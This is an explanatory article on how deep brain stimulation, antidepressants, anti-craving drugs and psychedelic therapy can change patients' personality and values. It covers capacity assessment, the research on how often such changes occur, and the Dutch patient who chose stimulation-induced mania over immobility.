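# Personality and value change from deep brain stimulation and psychiatric treatment

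## The treatments and the questions

Deep brain stimulation (DBS), antidepressants, anti-craving drugs and psychedelic therapy can change more than the symptoms they target. Patients may also develop a different temperament, different wishes or, occasionally, different convictions about what matters in life. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) traces much of the present debate to interviews from the early 2000s, in which some people who had received DBS for Parkinson's disease said they no longer felt like themselves.

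Joan, an invented patient, is 61 and has had Parkinson's disease for eleven years. She keeps the accounts for her parish, saves for her grandchildren and likes a quiet house. Before her operation she tells the neurologist that she wants steady hands but otherwise wants to stay as she is. Three months later her hands are steady, but she has also left the parish and thinks her old thrift was slightly ridiculous. She wants to sell the house and spend the money on a year of travelling and singing in bars. Her husband asks the neurologist to turn down the stimulation. Joan refuses and says she has never felt more like herself.

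### Four kinds of treatment

In DBS a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin of the chest, which a clinician can adjust or switch off from outside the body. Well over 200,000 people have had the operation, mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders that drugs no longer control well. Since 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also allowed it, under a special exemption, for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive thoughts and repeated rituals can fill a person's day. For depression it is still experimental. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) describes a trial in which the team says five of six patients went into remission. The trial had no control group, and the company behind the device plans larger trials for 2027.

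When DBS for Parkinson's disease changes what a patient values, that change is a side effect. Schermer (2011) points out in *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation* that patients sometimes welcome unintended effects, such as a lifted mood or a stronger libido. In psychiatry, side effects are harder to distinguish from intended effects. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) stress in *Becoming more oneself?* that people who seek DBS for OCD want to think, feel and act differently. Some change in the person is therefore the aim, but the same stimulation can also cause changes the patient didn't ask for.

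Doctors prescribe antidepressants for depression and anxiety disorders, and patients take them daily, often for years. The most familiar group, the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), includes fluoxetine (Prozac). Tens of millions of people take antidepressants, far more than receive any of the other three treatments. If a patient becomes more sociable or takes up new interests while on the drugs, doctors tend to attribute the change to recovery, though the drugs may also affect personality more directly.

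Doctors prescribe drugs that reduce craving to people with addictions. Naltrexone and acamprosate, for instance, help some people with alcohol dependence drink less or stay abstinent, and methadone and buprenorphine reduce craving and withdrawal in people dependent on opioids. These treatments are meant to change a desire, and any wider change in what the patient cares about may result from drinking or using drugs less.

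Psychedelic therapy consists of one or a few supervised sessions with a drug such as psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", usually with psychological support before and after. Most patients who have received it were volunteers in trials. *New 6-Month Data From Second Phase 3 Trial Confirms Rapid Effect* (Kuntz, 2026) describes a trial in volunteers whose depression earlier treatments had failed to relieve. By week six, after two doses of 25 mg, 39% of them had improved by at least a quarter on a standard depression scale, and the response lasted to week 26. This is a modest threshold, since researchers more often define a response as a halving of the score.

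*NDA Submission Complete* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the maker, Compass Pathways, completed its application to the FDA on 9 November 2026. *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?* (Parrish, 2026) describes a race for the first approval between Compass and a nonprofit, the Usona Institute. Researchers disagree about whether a changed outlook on life is a by-product of psychedelic therapy or the way it works. Many therapists in the field think it is the way the therapy works. If they are right, value change is close to being the aim of the treatment.

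### Traits, desires and values

A personality trait is a lasting pattern of feeling, thinking and acting. Psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires on five dimensions, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Joan has become more extraverted and probably less conscientious. A desire is any state of wanting something, however brief. Values are steadier and come with reasons. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) propose in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* that a person values something when she believes it is good and believes she has reason to pursue it. Joan valued thrift in this sense before the operation and no longer does.

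People also have desires about their own desires, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires. A man who craves whisky but wishes he did not may take naltrexone because of that second-order desire.

A treatment can change a person's desires without changing their values. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu discuss a 70-year-old man who, after DBS for Parkinson's disease, insisted on sex with his partner because of an urge he could not control. Each time the urge passed, he was back to normal and did not want to be like that. They contrast him with a patient whom stimulation has made apathetic, and who wants to continue it because he no longer cares about its effects, including the apathy itself. They find the second case much more troubling because the treatment has altered the grounds on which the patient decides, whereas the first man can still weigh his unwanted urges against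 his relief from Parkinson's symptoms and decide whether the treatment is worth it. The apathetic patient's consent to more stimulation is an example of induced approval, which is approval of a change produced by the change itself.

Authenticity means living by desires and values that are one's own. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes them one's own. Some look for a true self that a person discovers, others for one that she makes by her choices. Alienation, which is easier to recognise, is the experience of one's own feelings, acts or desires as foreign. One of de Haan's patients, whose sex drive rose sharply under stimulation, said she "felt as if there was someone standing next to me" who had the urges. Her therapist changed the settings and the feeling went away.

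The symptoms of an illness can feel foreign in the same way, as a compulsion to wash does to most people who have one. Psychiatrists call a symptom ego-syntonic when the patient experiences it as part of who she is and does not want it removed. Some people with anorexia nervosa see their wish to be thin this way, and to them, a treatment that removed it would take away part of who they are.

### Identity in two senses

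When Joan's husband complains that she is a different person, he does not mean that his wife has ceased to exist and been replaced by someone else. That would be a claim about numerical identity, the relation that makes someone today the same individual as someone last year. Philosophers disagree about what this relation depends on. On one view, Joan persists as long as the same living human animal does, so adjusting a stimulator could not make her a numerically different individual.

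On Derek Parfit's view, a person's survival depends on psychological links, such as memories of what she did, intentions she later carries out, and beliefs and desires she keeps. To survive from one day to the next, she needs at least half as many direct links as nearly all actual people have from each day to the next. Overlapping chains of such days then connect her to her distant past. Joan, who remembers her wedding and still takes sugar in her tea, is nowhere near falling below that threshold. Pugh judges it highly unlikely that DBS would break numerical identity on either view. If it did, the woman who consented to the operation would no longer exist to benefit from it, and any advance directive she had signed would bind someone else.

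Joan's husband is talking about narrative identity, which is who a person is according to the life story that connects her past, present and future. Joan's story was about thrift, duty and a long marriage, and he can't make sense of how it has changed. Such a change can be good or bad. Schermer notes that people's identities develop throughout life anyway, and that Parkinson's disease shapes them considerably even before surgery.

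### Capacity and its four abilities

Before the neurologist does anything about the stimulator, he needs to know whether Joan has the capacity to refuse. Capacity is the ability to make a particular treatment decision, and doctors presume that an adult has it until there is reason for doubt. Courts also use the term competence, as in competence to stand trial, which is a legal status with its own test. Legal standards for capacity vary by jurisdiction but generally draw on four abilities. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) listed them, and Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, turned them into questions doctors can ask patients.

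Expressing a choice is the simplest. The doctor asks the patient what she has decided. She may fail if her illness makes her keep changing her mind, for example by accepting surgery in the morning, refusing it at noon and accepting it again by evening. To test understanding, the doctor asks her to explain in her own words what is wrong, what the treatment would do, and what the risks and alternatives are. *Broad concepts and messy realities*, an analysis of 131 English court judgments from 2008 to 2018, quotes a judgment about a woman who could not connect sex with pregnancy and had almost no idea how her babies had come about.

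Appreciation means applying the facts to oneself. A severely depressed man may correctly say that an operation cures most people with his disease and still be unable to take in that it could cure him. Several articles covered by the systematic review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* single out appreciation as the ability that depressed patients lack. Reasoning is the ability to compare options and give reasons for picking one. A patient fails at this if she says she wants above all to avoid surgery, chooses the one option that requires it, and cannot see the conflict when the doctor points it out. Appelbaum insists that the test concerns how the patient reaches a decision, because patients have a right to make choices that others find unreasonable.

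A diagnosis alone doesn't establish whether a patient is competent to consent to treatment. According to figures Appelbaum collected, about half of patients hospitalized with acute schizophrenia have trouble with at least one of the abilities, compared with 20 to 25% of those admitted with depression. Doctors who judge by general impression are unreliable. In one study, five physicians watched recorded assessments and agreed about as often as chance would predict (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Giving physicians specific legal standards raised kappa to 0.46, which still leaves considerable disagreement. In practice, doctors also require patients to perform better when more is at stake, a "sliding scale" that Appelbaum defends and some commentators reject.

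Joan would probably pass a capacity assessment, because she can say what the stimulator does, predict that the money will run out, and explain why she prefers the singing. None of the four abilities concerns where a wish came from. Appreciation comes closest, but instruments differ in how they assess it. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a systematic review, reports that some check whether patients acknowledge their illness, others check whether they can anticipate the consequences of a decision, and several do both. If the neurologist believes that the current has made Joan hypomanic (elated and overactive, short of full mania), but she insists that nothing is wrong with her, she could fail the first type of instrument and pass the second.

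Stimulation can remove decision-making capacity. Schermer cites patients who became manic under DBS and refused any change of settings because they could not see that they were ill. Schermer also describes a rarer dilemma, that of a Dutch man who had capacity only with the stimulator off, which left him bedridden.

### Three questions

Joan, her husband and her neurologist could argue for a long time while answering different questions. One might be asking whether Joan changed, another whether the change is hers, and the third whose judgment of it should count.

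Whether someone changed sounds like a plain matter of fact, and people still answer it in confusing ways. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 patients between six months and seven and a half years after DBS for OCD. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four that they had not changed as persons, and one that she was on the whole less herself. But among the thirteen, some said that they had changed totally and others that they had not changed at all, and they meant the same thing: the illness had receded and this was who they were without it. De Haan and colleagues suggest that some had their conduct in mind, which had changed a lot, and others their convictions, which mostly had not. (What caused a change is a further issue. These patients also had behavioural therapy, and some of what they described might follow any recovery from decades of illness.)

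We can't infer whether the change in Joan is her own just from the fact that she has changed. Pugh reviews the main theories of authenticity and finds none on which becoming "a different person" is enough to make a change inauthentic. Whether the patient likes the result doesn't settle the question either. "Janet", in the Dutch interviews, had lost friends since the operation because she spoke her mind, and she cared less about other people than she used to. She disliked this, but she thought it was who she really was and that OCD had made her adapt to everyone else.

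The people involved disagree, which raises the question of whose verdict counts. "Adrian", another of the 18, lost about 95% of his compulsions and became talkative and spontaneous. He believed he was now the man he would have been if he hadn't developed OCD at 13. His wife was glad the compulsions had mostly gone, but he talked to strangers in shops and missed the signs that he was annoying them. She felt this was not the man she had married. When the team tried other stimulation settings, the compulsions came straight back.

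*Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that several research groups have found the same split between patients, who feel freed, and their families, who mourn the loss of familiar traits. In one case, a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome preferred her new, more "normal" self, while her family worried about changes in her political and religious views. It is hard to tell from this literature how common such conflicts are, because 65 of the 77 works reviewed are opinion pieces or discussions of other people's work, and only two contain quantitative data.

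No one is a fully reliable judge of how treatment has changed a patient. The stimulation may have shaped the patient's own opinion. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease whose relatives found them more impulsive after surgery, though the patients noticed no change. Relatives may never have known the patient without the illness, and they have their own interest in the result because they have to live with it. The therapist usually has to weigh the patient's account against the relatives' account.

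Small changes to Joan's story show that answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Suppose her sister remembers that Joan sang in a dance band at nineteen and gave it up when their father fell ill. Joan has then changed a great deal since the operation, but the change may well be hers. Or suppose that she is still thrifty and attached to her parish, and the only change is an urge to gamble, which she hates. On most accounts that change is not hers, and nobody needs to ask whose verdict counts, because Joan before the operation, Joan now and her husband would all want the current reduced. Or suppose that her values are the same and she has only stopped deferring to her husband now that she can drive again. He says that she has changed, but she disagrees, and it is hard to see why his discomfort should decide the settings of her stimulator.

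The case in which Joan wants to sell the house is more difficult. She has changed by any measure, but whether the change is hers depends on what authenticity is. Even someone sure that it is not hers would have to explain why a neurologist may overrule a woman who has capacity. If an advance directive recorded her earlier wish to stay as she was, the neurologist would have two conflicting instructions from the same patient.

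## How deep brain stimulation changes people, and how often

Before Joan's neurologist chooses between her earlier wishes and her present ones, he needs to find out whether the stimulator changed her. It may well have, since clinicians have seen patients become euphoric within 15 minutes of a voltage increase. But three months after surgery, Joan is probably also taking much less medication, she can use her hands again, and her disease has progressed. Each of these can change how a person behaves, and researchers have had great trouble separating their effects.

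### How the current reaches mood

To treat Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually target the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Anatomists have traditionally divided it into three territories. The upper, outer part belongs to circuits that control movement, and surgeons aim to stimulate this part. The lower, inner part belongs to circuits involved in thinking and planning. The part nearest the midline belongs to limbic circuits, which deal with emotion and reward.

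The implanted lead has several contacts, one above the other. After the operation, a clinician chooses which contacts to activate and sets the amplitude (in volts or milliamps), the length of each pulse and the number of pulses per second. A higher amplitude affects more tissue. In monopolar mode, the current runs between a contact and the pulse generator in the chest and spreads in a rough sphere around the contact. In bipolar mode, it runs between two contacts on the same lead and spreads less.

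Mood tends to change when the clinician activates a lower contact or raises the amplitude. Nobody has fully established why, but the usual explanation is that current spreads from the movement territory into the other two and disturbs the dopamine circuits that handle reward. Some researchers suspect that it also activates the medial forebrain bundle, a fibre tract in the same reward system.

*Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease*, a chart review from the University of California at San Francisco, describes "Mr. A", a calm man of 73 who said little. A clinician raised the voltage on one electrode contact from 2.7 to 3.5 volts, and about 15 minutes later Mr. A was agitated and very talkative. The clinician lowered the voltage and the agitation stopped. Two weeks later, the clinic tried the same settings again, and he became euphoric, paced the office, grabbed an examiner's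 leg and conducted an imaginary orchestra. This behavior also stopped when the voltage came down.

Clinicians can't always solve the problem by choosing another contact, because the contact that lifts mood is sometimes the one that works best on movement. "Mr. D", 65, tried two contacts at home. The lower one controlled his tremor best, but within hours it made him restless and giddy. The higher one didn't affect his mood, but it didn't control the tremor well enough. His clinicians went back to the lower contact and raised the voltage very slowly, and he reached 2.9 volts without the giddiness.

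In *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, the neurosurgeon Donatus Cyron (2016) doubts that more accurate electrode placement could prevent such effects entirely. Some anatomists question whether the three territories are clearly separate, he notes, and even if they are, the movement territory is so small that current from today's electrodes will almost inevitably spread beyond it. He thinks patients prone to psychiatric complications might do better with electrodes in the globus pallidus interna, another target, which relieves movement symptoms nearly as well, though patients can't cut their medication as much. Trial results conflict on whether this target affects mood less.

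### What else changes after surgery

Parkinson's patients take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and often dopamine agonists, which mimic dopamine. Stimulation relieves many of the same symptoms, so doctors usually reduce these drugs after surgery, sometimes drastically. *Changes in sensor recorded activity patterns and neuropsychiatric symptoms* describes five patients whose average daily dose fell from the equivalent of 1,432 mg of levodopa to 545 mg.

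The drugs themselves strongly affect behaviour. Before his operation, while on a dopamine agonist, Mr. D gambled, made risky investments and compulsively took on household projects. He stopped when he came off the drug. Patients may also have too much dopamine for a while after surgery, because they need less medication once the stimulation is working but their doses take time to come down. *Local Field Potential Biomarkers of Non‐Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* attributes a raised risk of impulse-control disorders in the first adjustment phase to this temporary excess. Later, the cut in medication may contribute to apathy.

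Surgery can affect mood before anyone turns on the stimulator. "Mr. B", another patient in the San Francisco review, was disinhibited and lacked empathy two days after his operation, when his stimulator was still off. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson’s Disease*, a case report with a literature review, cites a study of anger in 322 DBS patients. Those with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus became angrier in the first few months. Their anger scores were higher if the surgeon had passed electrodes through the brain more times, and the scores did not change when the stimulator was off. This suggests that a small injury from the operation caused the anger.

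Parkinson's disease also changes people who have not had surgery. According to *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, earlier research has described patients as introverted, tense and cautious, with higher neuroticism and lower openness and extraversion than other people, and both the drugs and the progress of the disease can alter traits further. Recovery can change people too, since someone who has organised a marriage and a working life around an illness may have to reorganise both when it recedes. Doctors who treat epilepsy with surgery call the difficulty of adjusting to being well the "burden of normality", and researchers have borrowed the term for DBS.

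The case report on "Mr. R" shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In the first months after his operation he had more energy, and his daughter compared him to a teenage boy. At about five months he became so agitated on the way to the clinic that he crushed his glasses and cut his face. A clinician moved the stimulation to a higher contact on the left side, and two days later Mr. R reported that the anger had gone. At seventeen months he was furious and paranoid again. He believed teenagers were breaking into the house, tried to get his gun, and swung his cane at his daughter while she was driving along a cliff road.

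This time nobody had recently changed his stimulation settings, and he began to improve before anyone adjusted them. A psychiatrist then learned that he had been forced out of his job, was suing his employer, quarrelled daily with his wife and had been drinking heavily on the day of the incident with the cane. His family had found him angry and unrecognisable in both episodes, but his doctors attributed the second to these troubles and to his declining cognition.

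### Hypomania, impulsivity and apathy

Hypomania, or something close to it, is the most dramatic of the common mood effects. In the San Francisco review, stimulation caused elevated mood in 9 of 82 patients (11%). All 82 had seen the centre's psychiatrist, so the general rate may well be lower. Other studies of subthalamic stimulation have reported hypomania or mania in 4 to 15% of patients, often in the first three months.

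In the five cases the review describes in detail, episodes lasted between half an hour and six months. "Mr. E" slept little, spent 10 to 12 hours a day reading about Parkinson's disease online and believed he was going to solve it. His clinicians reduced the current and his mood settled, but his movement got worse, so he turned the current back up himself and his racing speech returned. Four of the five men had symptoms at lower amplitudes than earlier studies would have predicted. All four already had some vulnerability, such as past addiction or impulse-control problems, or a family history of bipolar disorder, which seems to have made them more susceptible to the stimulation.

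Stimulation and dopamine drugs seem to affect different kinds of impulsivity. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* describes computational models in which stimulation mainly speeds up decisions, while the drugs mainly change how people respond to rewards and risks. If these models are right, the drugs are more likely than stimulation to cause gambling. New addictive behaviour sometimes appears after surgery, probably because the electrode is misplaced or doctors have not reduced the drugs enough, but many patients improve. In a 12-month study of operated and unoperated patients, the severity of impulse-control disorders did not differ significantly between the groups in the long term, and lower drug doses explained most of an early improvement in the operated group.

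Apathy, a loss of drive and interest, is easier to miss than either, because patients who have it are unlikely to report it. In Cyron's experience, it can emerge as the early elation fades and then last for years. Parkinson's News Today's *Deep Brain Stimulation Improves Some Parkinson’s Symptoms* reports a greater risk of apathy in a long-term French study of 69 patients who had the surgery. It is unclear whether the stimulation or the reduction in medication is responsible.

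Most of these states pass or respond to a change in treatment, and a doctor would call them complications. They still matter to the question of values, because a man can sell a house during three months of elation, and a woman who is apathetic for three years may drop the friendships and projects that used to express what she cared about.

### The dispute over frequency

In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and C. Ineichen criticized their own field in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble*, a review of more than 1,535 articles. They found that theoretical papers about the threat DBS poses to personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and self had multiplied, while first-hand evidence remained scarce.

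Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, find it most striking that only 12.5% of the primary studies in that review gave significant evidence of a link. None of the eight primary studies had a control group. The personality changes that ethicists described might therefore have been trouble readjusting to ordinary life, or an old psychiatric problem that the movement symptoms had masked. Shaw and colleagues likewise note that reviews have not consistently accounted for disease progression, medication changes and earlier psychiatric illness.

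Cyron had argued nearly the opposite two years earlier. He thought that hypomania in particular might be systematically underestimated, because it can look like success on the usual questionnaires. An elated patient scores better on a depression scale and reports a better quality of life, and the surgeon is pleased. Meanwhile, the family may be living with someone who drives recklessly and treats them with contempt. Self-report scales are bound to miss a patient's failure to notice other people's needs.

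Cyron's evidence is largely his own experience as a surgeon and what patients' representatives have told him, so it can't establish how often side effects occur. But he operates on these patients and wants to defend the procedure, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its side effects. His argument about questionnaires holds regardless of how many such patients he has seen.

Several of the direct replies to Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen accept part of their criticism. Pugh and colleagues agree that these changes are relatively rare and that ethicists have probably written so much about them because they are philosophically interesting. They want far more evidence on prevalence, but in the meantime they defend case reports and reasoning from known brain mechanisms as legitimate, if weaker, evidence. In *It's Not Just Counting That Counts*, Robyn Bluhm and Laura Cabrera object to relying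 on counting alone.

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2020) answered the critics in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*. They held that only established and replicable data can show whether the evidence is sufficient. They also argued that ethicists who assert personality changes without good evidence bear a large share of the responsibility if fear of such changes leads people with Parkinson's disease to refuse or delay an operation that would help them. They did not deny that such changes may occur. They called them a critical ethical concern and asked for better instruments to measure them.

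Much of the disagreement about how often deep brain stimulation changes people comes from what researchers count. One systematic review of 1,398 patients, cited in the report on Mr. R, put hypomania at 4% and personality change at under 0.5%. Those figures come from published reports, so they include only changes that someone noticed and thought worth recording. When researchers ask patients and relatives directly whether anything is different, sometimes well over half say yes. This gap of more than a hundredfold comes from the method, not from differences between patients.

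### What switching the stimulator off can show

DBS seems to make it easy to test what causes a change in a person, because a researcher can compare the same person with the stimulator on and off. Pugh and colleagues examine what this comparison could reveal about whether the current changes the person directly or indirectly, by relieving the illness.

| Scenario | Stimulator on | Stimulator off | What it suggests |
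|---|---|---|---|
| A | No relief of symptoms, but the person changes | No change in the person | The current changes the person directly |
| B | Relief of symptoms, and the person stays the same | No change in the person | Relief alone need not change the person |
| C | Relief of symptoms, and the person changes | No change in the person | Either explanation could be right |

Scenario C is the hardest to interpret, and many reported cases resemble it. Suppose the neurologist persuades Joan to spend a day with her stimulator off. Her hands start to shake again, and by evening she is worrying about money and has lost interest in the trip. Perhaps the current had been acting on the limbic part of her subthalamic nucleus, or perhaps she stopped planning a year of travel because she can't hold a cup steady. Switching off the stimulator removed the current and the relief from her symptoms at the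 same time, so the test can't show which of them mattered, even if it is repeated.

To separate the two, researchers would need a randomised control group of people who started from the same point as the DBS patients and improved as much without DBS. If only the DBS group changed, relief could not be the explanation. Pugh and colleagues doubt that anyone could recruit such a group. DBS is often a last resort, so few candidates have another treatment that would help them as much. Surgery that destroys a small piece of brain tissue is one possibility, but in Parkinson's disease it causes more adverse effects and brings less improvement than DBS. It would be hard to justify assigning people to it to answer this question.

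Clinicians can sometimes learn a little more about the cause of an individual patient's unwanted change by varying the settings. Mr. D was giddy on the contact that best relieved his tremor and not on the other one, which looks like scenario C. But after a slow increase, he could use the contact that worked best at a higher voltage without becoming giddy, which is close to scenario B. Relief from tremor was evidently not enough to make him giddy. Leads that steer the current in one direction could allow finer tests. If relief and the unwanted change rise and fall together as the current moves, stimulating the target itself probably causes both, whereas if one changes without the other, the unwanted change more likely comes from current spilling into neighbouring tissue.

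Such tests work best for changes that come and go quickly. Long stimulation may alter the connections between brain cells, so a change that persists after switching off could still be an effect of the current. It could also be an effect of the operation, as the anger scores suggest. Expectation may play a part too. De Haan and colleagues cite a trial of DBS for depression in which 3 of 15 patients responded to real stimulation and 2 of 14 to sham stimulation, with the device implanted but not delivering treatment. *Low-frequency activity in the subthalamic nucleus informs about the acute neuropsychiatric state*, by a team in Bern, addresses one confounder, medication, by testing patients in all four combinations of medication and stimulation, on and off. This design can separate the effects of the current from those of the drugs, but not from those of the relief that the current brings.

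Pugh and colleagues think that the cause matters less than the dispute implies. If a patient has become reckless, that is a clinical and moral problem whether it came from the stimulation or from recovery. They think the cause would matter in a choice between DBS and an equally safe and effective treatment that did not alter personality directly, but most candidates for DBS have no such choice. They seem right about whether a change deserves attention, but their view is less convincing about what to do next. As de Haan and colleagues observe, some changes call for adjusting the stimulator rather than expecting the patient or the family to adjust. Mr. R needed a different electrode contact the first time, and help with his drinking and his marriage the second time.

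### Studies that compare or follow patients

Among recent studies, a small one from Lund, Sweden, comes closest to supplying the missing control group. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 DBS patients with 15 who had a pump that delivers levodopa gel continuously into the intestine. Each patient and one close relative marked whether each of the 44 characteristics in a Big Five questionnaire had increased, decreased or stayed the same since treatment began.

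Eleven of the 17 DBS patients and ten of the 15 pump patients described changes in themselves that amounted to lower conscientiousness. Relatives reported higher neuroticism in 14 of the DBS patients and 11 of the pump patients. The pump patients received no brain stimulation, so stimulation can't explain their changes, and it may not be needed to explain the similar changes in the DBS patients.

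Twelve DBS patients reported a decrease in extraversion, while pump patients tended to find themselves more outgoing and more curious. Scharfenort and colleagues suggest that medication may partly explain the difference, because doctors usually reduce dopamine drugs after DBS, whereas the pump supplies them steadily. Eight of the 17 DBS patients thought they had become more agreeable, but their relatives were more inclined to report a decrease.

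The scoring inflates these percentages. A patient who marked one extraversion item as lower and the other seven as unchanged counted as having become less extraverted. People also had to remember back a median of four years for DBS and half a year for the pump, so the disease had much longer to progress in the DBS group. Patients were not randomly assigned to their treatments. The study is good evidence that families notice changes after both treatments, but it provides little evidence of how large those changes are.

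Merner, Frazier and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic avoided relying on memory by starting before surgery. For *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), they asked consecutive patients with Parkinson's disease to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Patients most often named humour, optimism, sociability and similar qualities. Patients and their care partners marked on a line how strongly the patient showed each characteristic, before the operation and again at 6 and 12 months. Forty-nine pairs completed all three rounds.

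Average ratings from both patients and partners went up. Merner and colleagues counted a change between the first rating and the one at six months as meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation. By that measure, 23 patients gained on at least one characteristic they valued and 4 lost. In the partners' ratings, 21 gained and 4 lost. This is probably the most useful result available for someone like Joan, who is deciding whether to have the operation, because it concerns what patients themselves wanted to keep.

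The study had no control group, so it can't show that DBS produced the gains. Merner and colleagues found no significant correlation between the gains and improvement in movement, which counts a little against the idea that people just felt better because they could move. But 49 pairs are too few to rule out a weak connection. They are also too few to estimate the rate of loss precisely, because 4 out of 49 is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 20%.

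The design also tracks only what patients feared losing, so it can miss new traits or behaviours they might acquire. For example, if a man named his sense of humour and kept it but started driving recklessly, he would count as unharmed. Cyron's worry applies here too, because mild hypomania could easily raise someone's score for energy or confidence. That is less likely as a general explanation because the care partners agreed and the ratings were still higher at 12 months, when most early elation should have passed.

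Elsenbach, Astalosch and colleagues (2026) tested 27 patients in Berlin on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, and found it stable one year after subthalamic surgery. That is reassuring given Cyron's fear that patients become blind to others, although someone can pass such a test in a clinic and still be inconsiderate at home. Ning, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing deep brain stimulation and best medical treatment*, set out to pool the randomised trials because the wider effects of DBS on thinking and mood were still controversial.

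### Estrangement, and becoming more oneself

Unlike ratings, interviews can convey what it is like to be the person who has changed. The best known of the early interviews appear in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease: A Distressed Mind in a Repaired Body?* (Schüpbach and colleagues, 2006). Patients whose movement had improved greatly described trouble in their marriages, and one said she felt like an "electric doll". Ethicists have quoted the phrase ever since as a sign of what stimulation does to the self. But in a companion article, the research group attributed the patients' difficulties to returning to family, social and working life, and not directly to a modified personality.

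Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017), in *I Miss Being Me*, interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease who had received DBS. Eight described some degree of estrangement from themselves, often intermittent. All eight had felt alienated by their illness before surgery. The four patients who had not experienced Parkinson's as an intrusion reported no estrangement afterwards, and the other five accounts were too unclear to classify. Gilbert and colleagues infer that the more alien the illness felt, the more estranged the patient is likely to feel after treatment. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and the interviews took place only after surgery, when patients who felt estranged may have remembered their illness differently.

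The worst affected patient was a 52-year-old woman who developed mania and attempted suicide. Nine days after surgery she walked ten kilometres to an appointment and bought a backless dress on the way, which was quite unlike her. Her children said they didn't recognise her, and she wanted the implant taken out. It was more common, however, for patients to feel estranged while they were getting better. One woman felt 15 years younger and so strong that she misjudged what she could do and tried to move a pool table. She ruptured a disc and spent two months in a wheelchair.

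By contrast, most of the 18 Dutch patients with OCD felt more themselves after DBS. This doesn't establish how common the feeling is among people with OCD, because de Haan and colleagues chose participants for variety, and therapists sometimes recommended people whose experiences were unusual. The surgeons also targeted a different area, the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the brain's reward system.

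*Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (Acevedo, Castle and colleagues, 2023) reports similar accounts from six patients in Melbourne and six of their carers. The patients spoke of feeling lighter and more present, and of having room for interests that OCD had crowded out. Acevedo and colleagues describe this as a self that re-emerges and develops once the illness is under control. However, they had invited only people who had responded to the treatment. Even so, one of the six patients noticed no change in their life beyond a slight easing of symptoms, and two carers had hoped for more.

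In the interviews, whether people felt estranged from a change or at home with it did not depend simply on whether it came from the stimulation or from recovery. Shortly after a clinician turned up her stimulator, one of the Australian patients set off on foot to join her husband, a journey that would have taken days. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me," she said. Knowing about the adjustment reassured her, because it meant that someone could fix the problem. In the Dutch interviews, Adrian's taste in music changed from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash within minutes of a clinician switching on the current, but he came to think that he was arriving at his natural self.

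## The Dutch patient who chose to stay stimulated

The Dutch man whom Schermer mentions lost his mental capacity whenever the stimulation was strong enough to get him out of bed, whereas Joan would probably keep hers at any setting her neurologist tried. Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004) described his case in *Manipulation of mental competence*, published in a Dutch medical journal, and ethicists have argued about it since.

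The patient was 62 and had advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, he went into hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts, and his doctors judged that he lacked capacity. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgment, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that gave him both tolerable movement and a sound mind.

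That left him a choice between living in a nursing home, lucid but severely disabled, and living in a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move acceptably and manage everyday tasks. After a thorough ethical evaluation, he made the decision with the stimulation off, because his doctors considered him capable of making it in that state. He chose the ward and entered it under a legal commitment, in accordance with his wish. Commitment usually keeps people in hospital against their will, but here it was presumably used because he could not validly consent to staying once he was manic again.

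Leentjens retold the story thirteen years later with two ethicists, Horstkötter and de Wert, in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017). In this version, the problem develops gradually. A lower level of stimulation did too little for the man's movement, and a higher level made him disinhibited and impaired his judgment. As the disease progressed, the range of settings that avoided both problems shrank until he had to choose between them. The paper describes disinhibition rather than mania and leaves out the debts, the failed drug and the psychiatric commitment, so the harm he agreed to accept looks smaller than it was.

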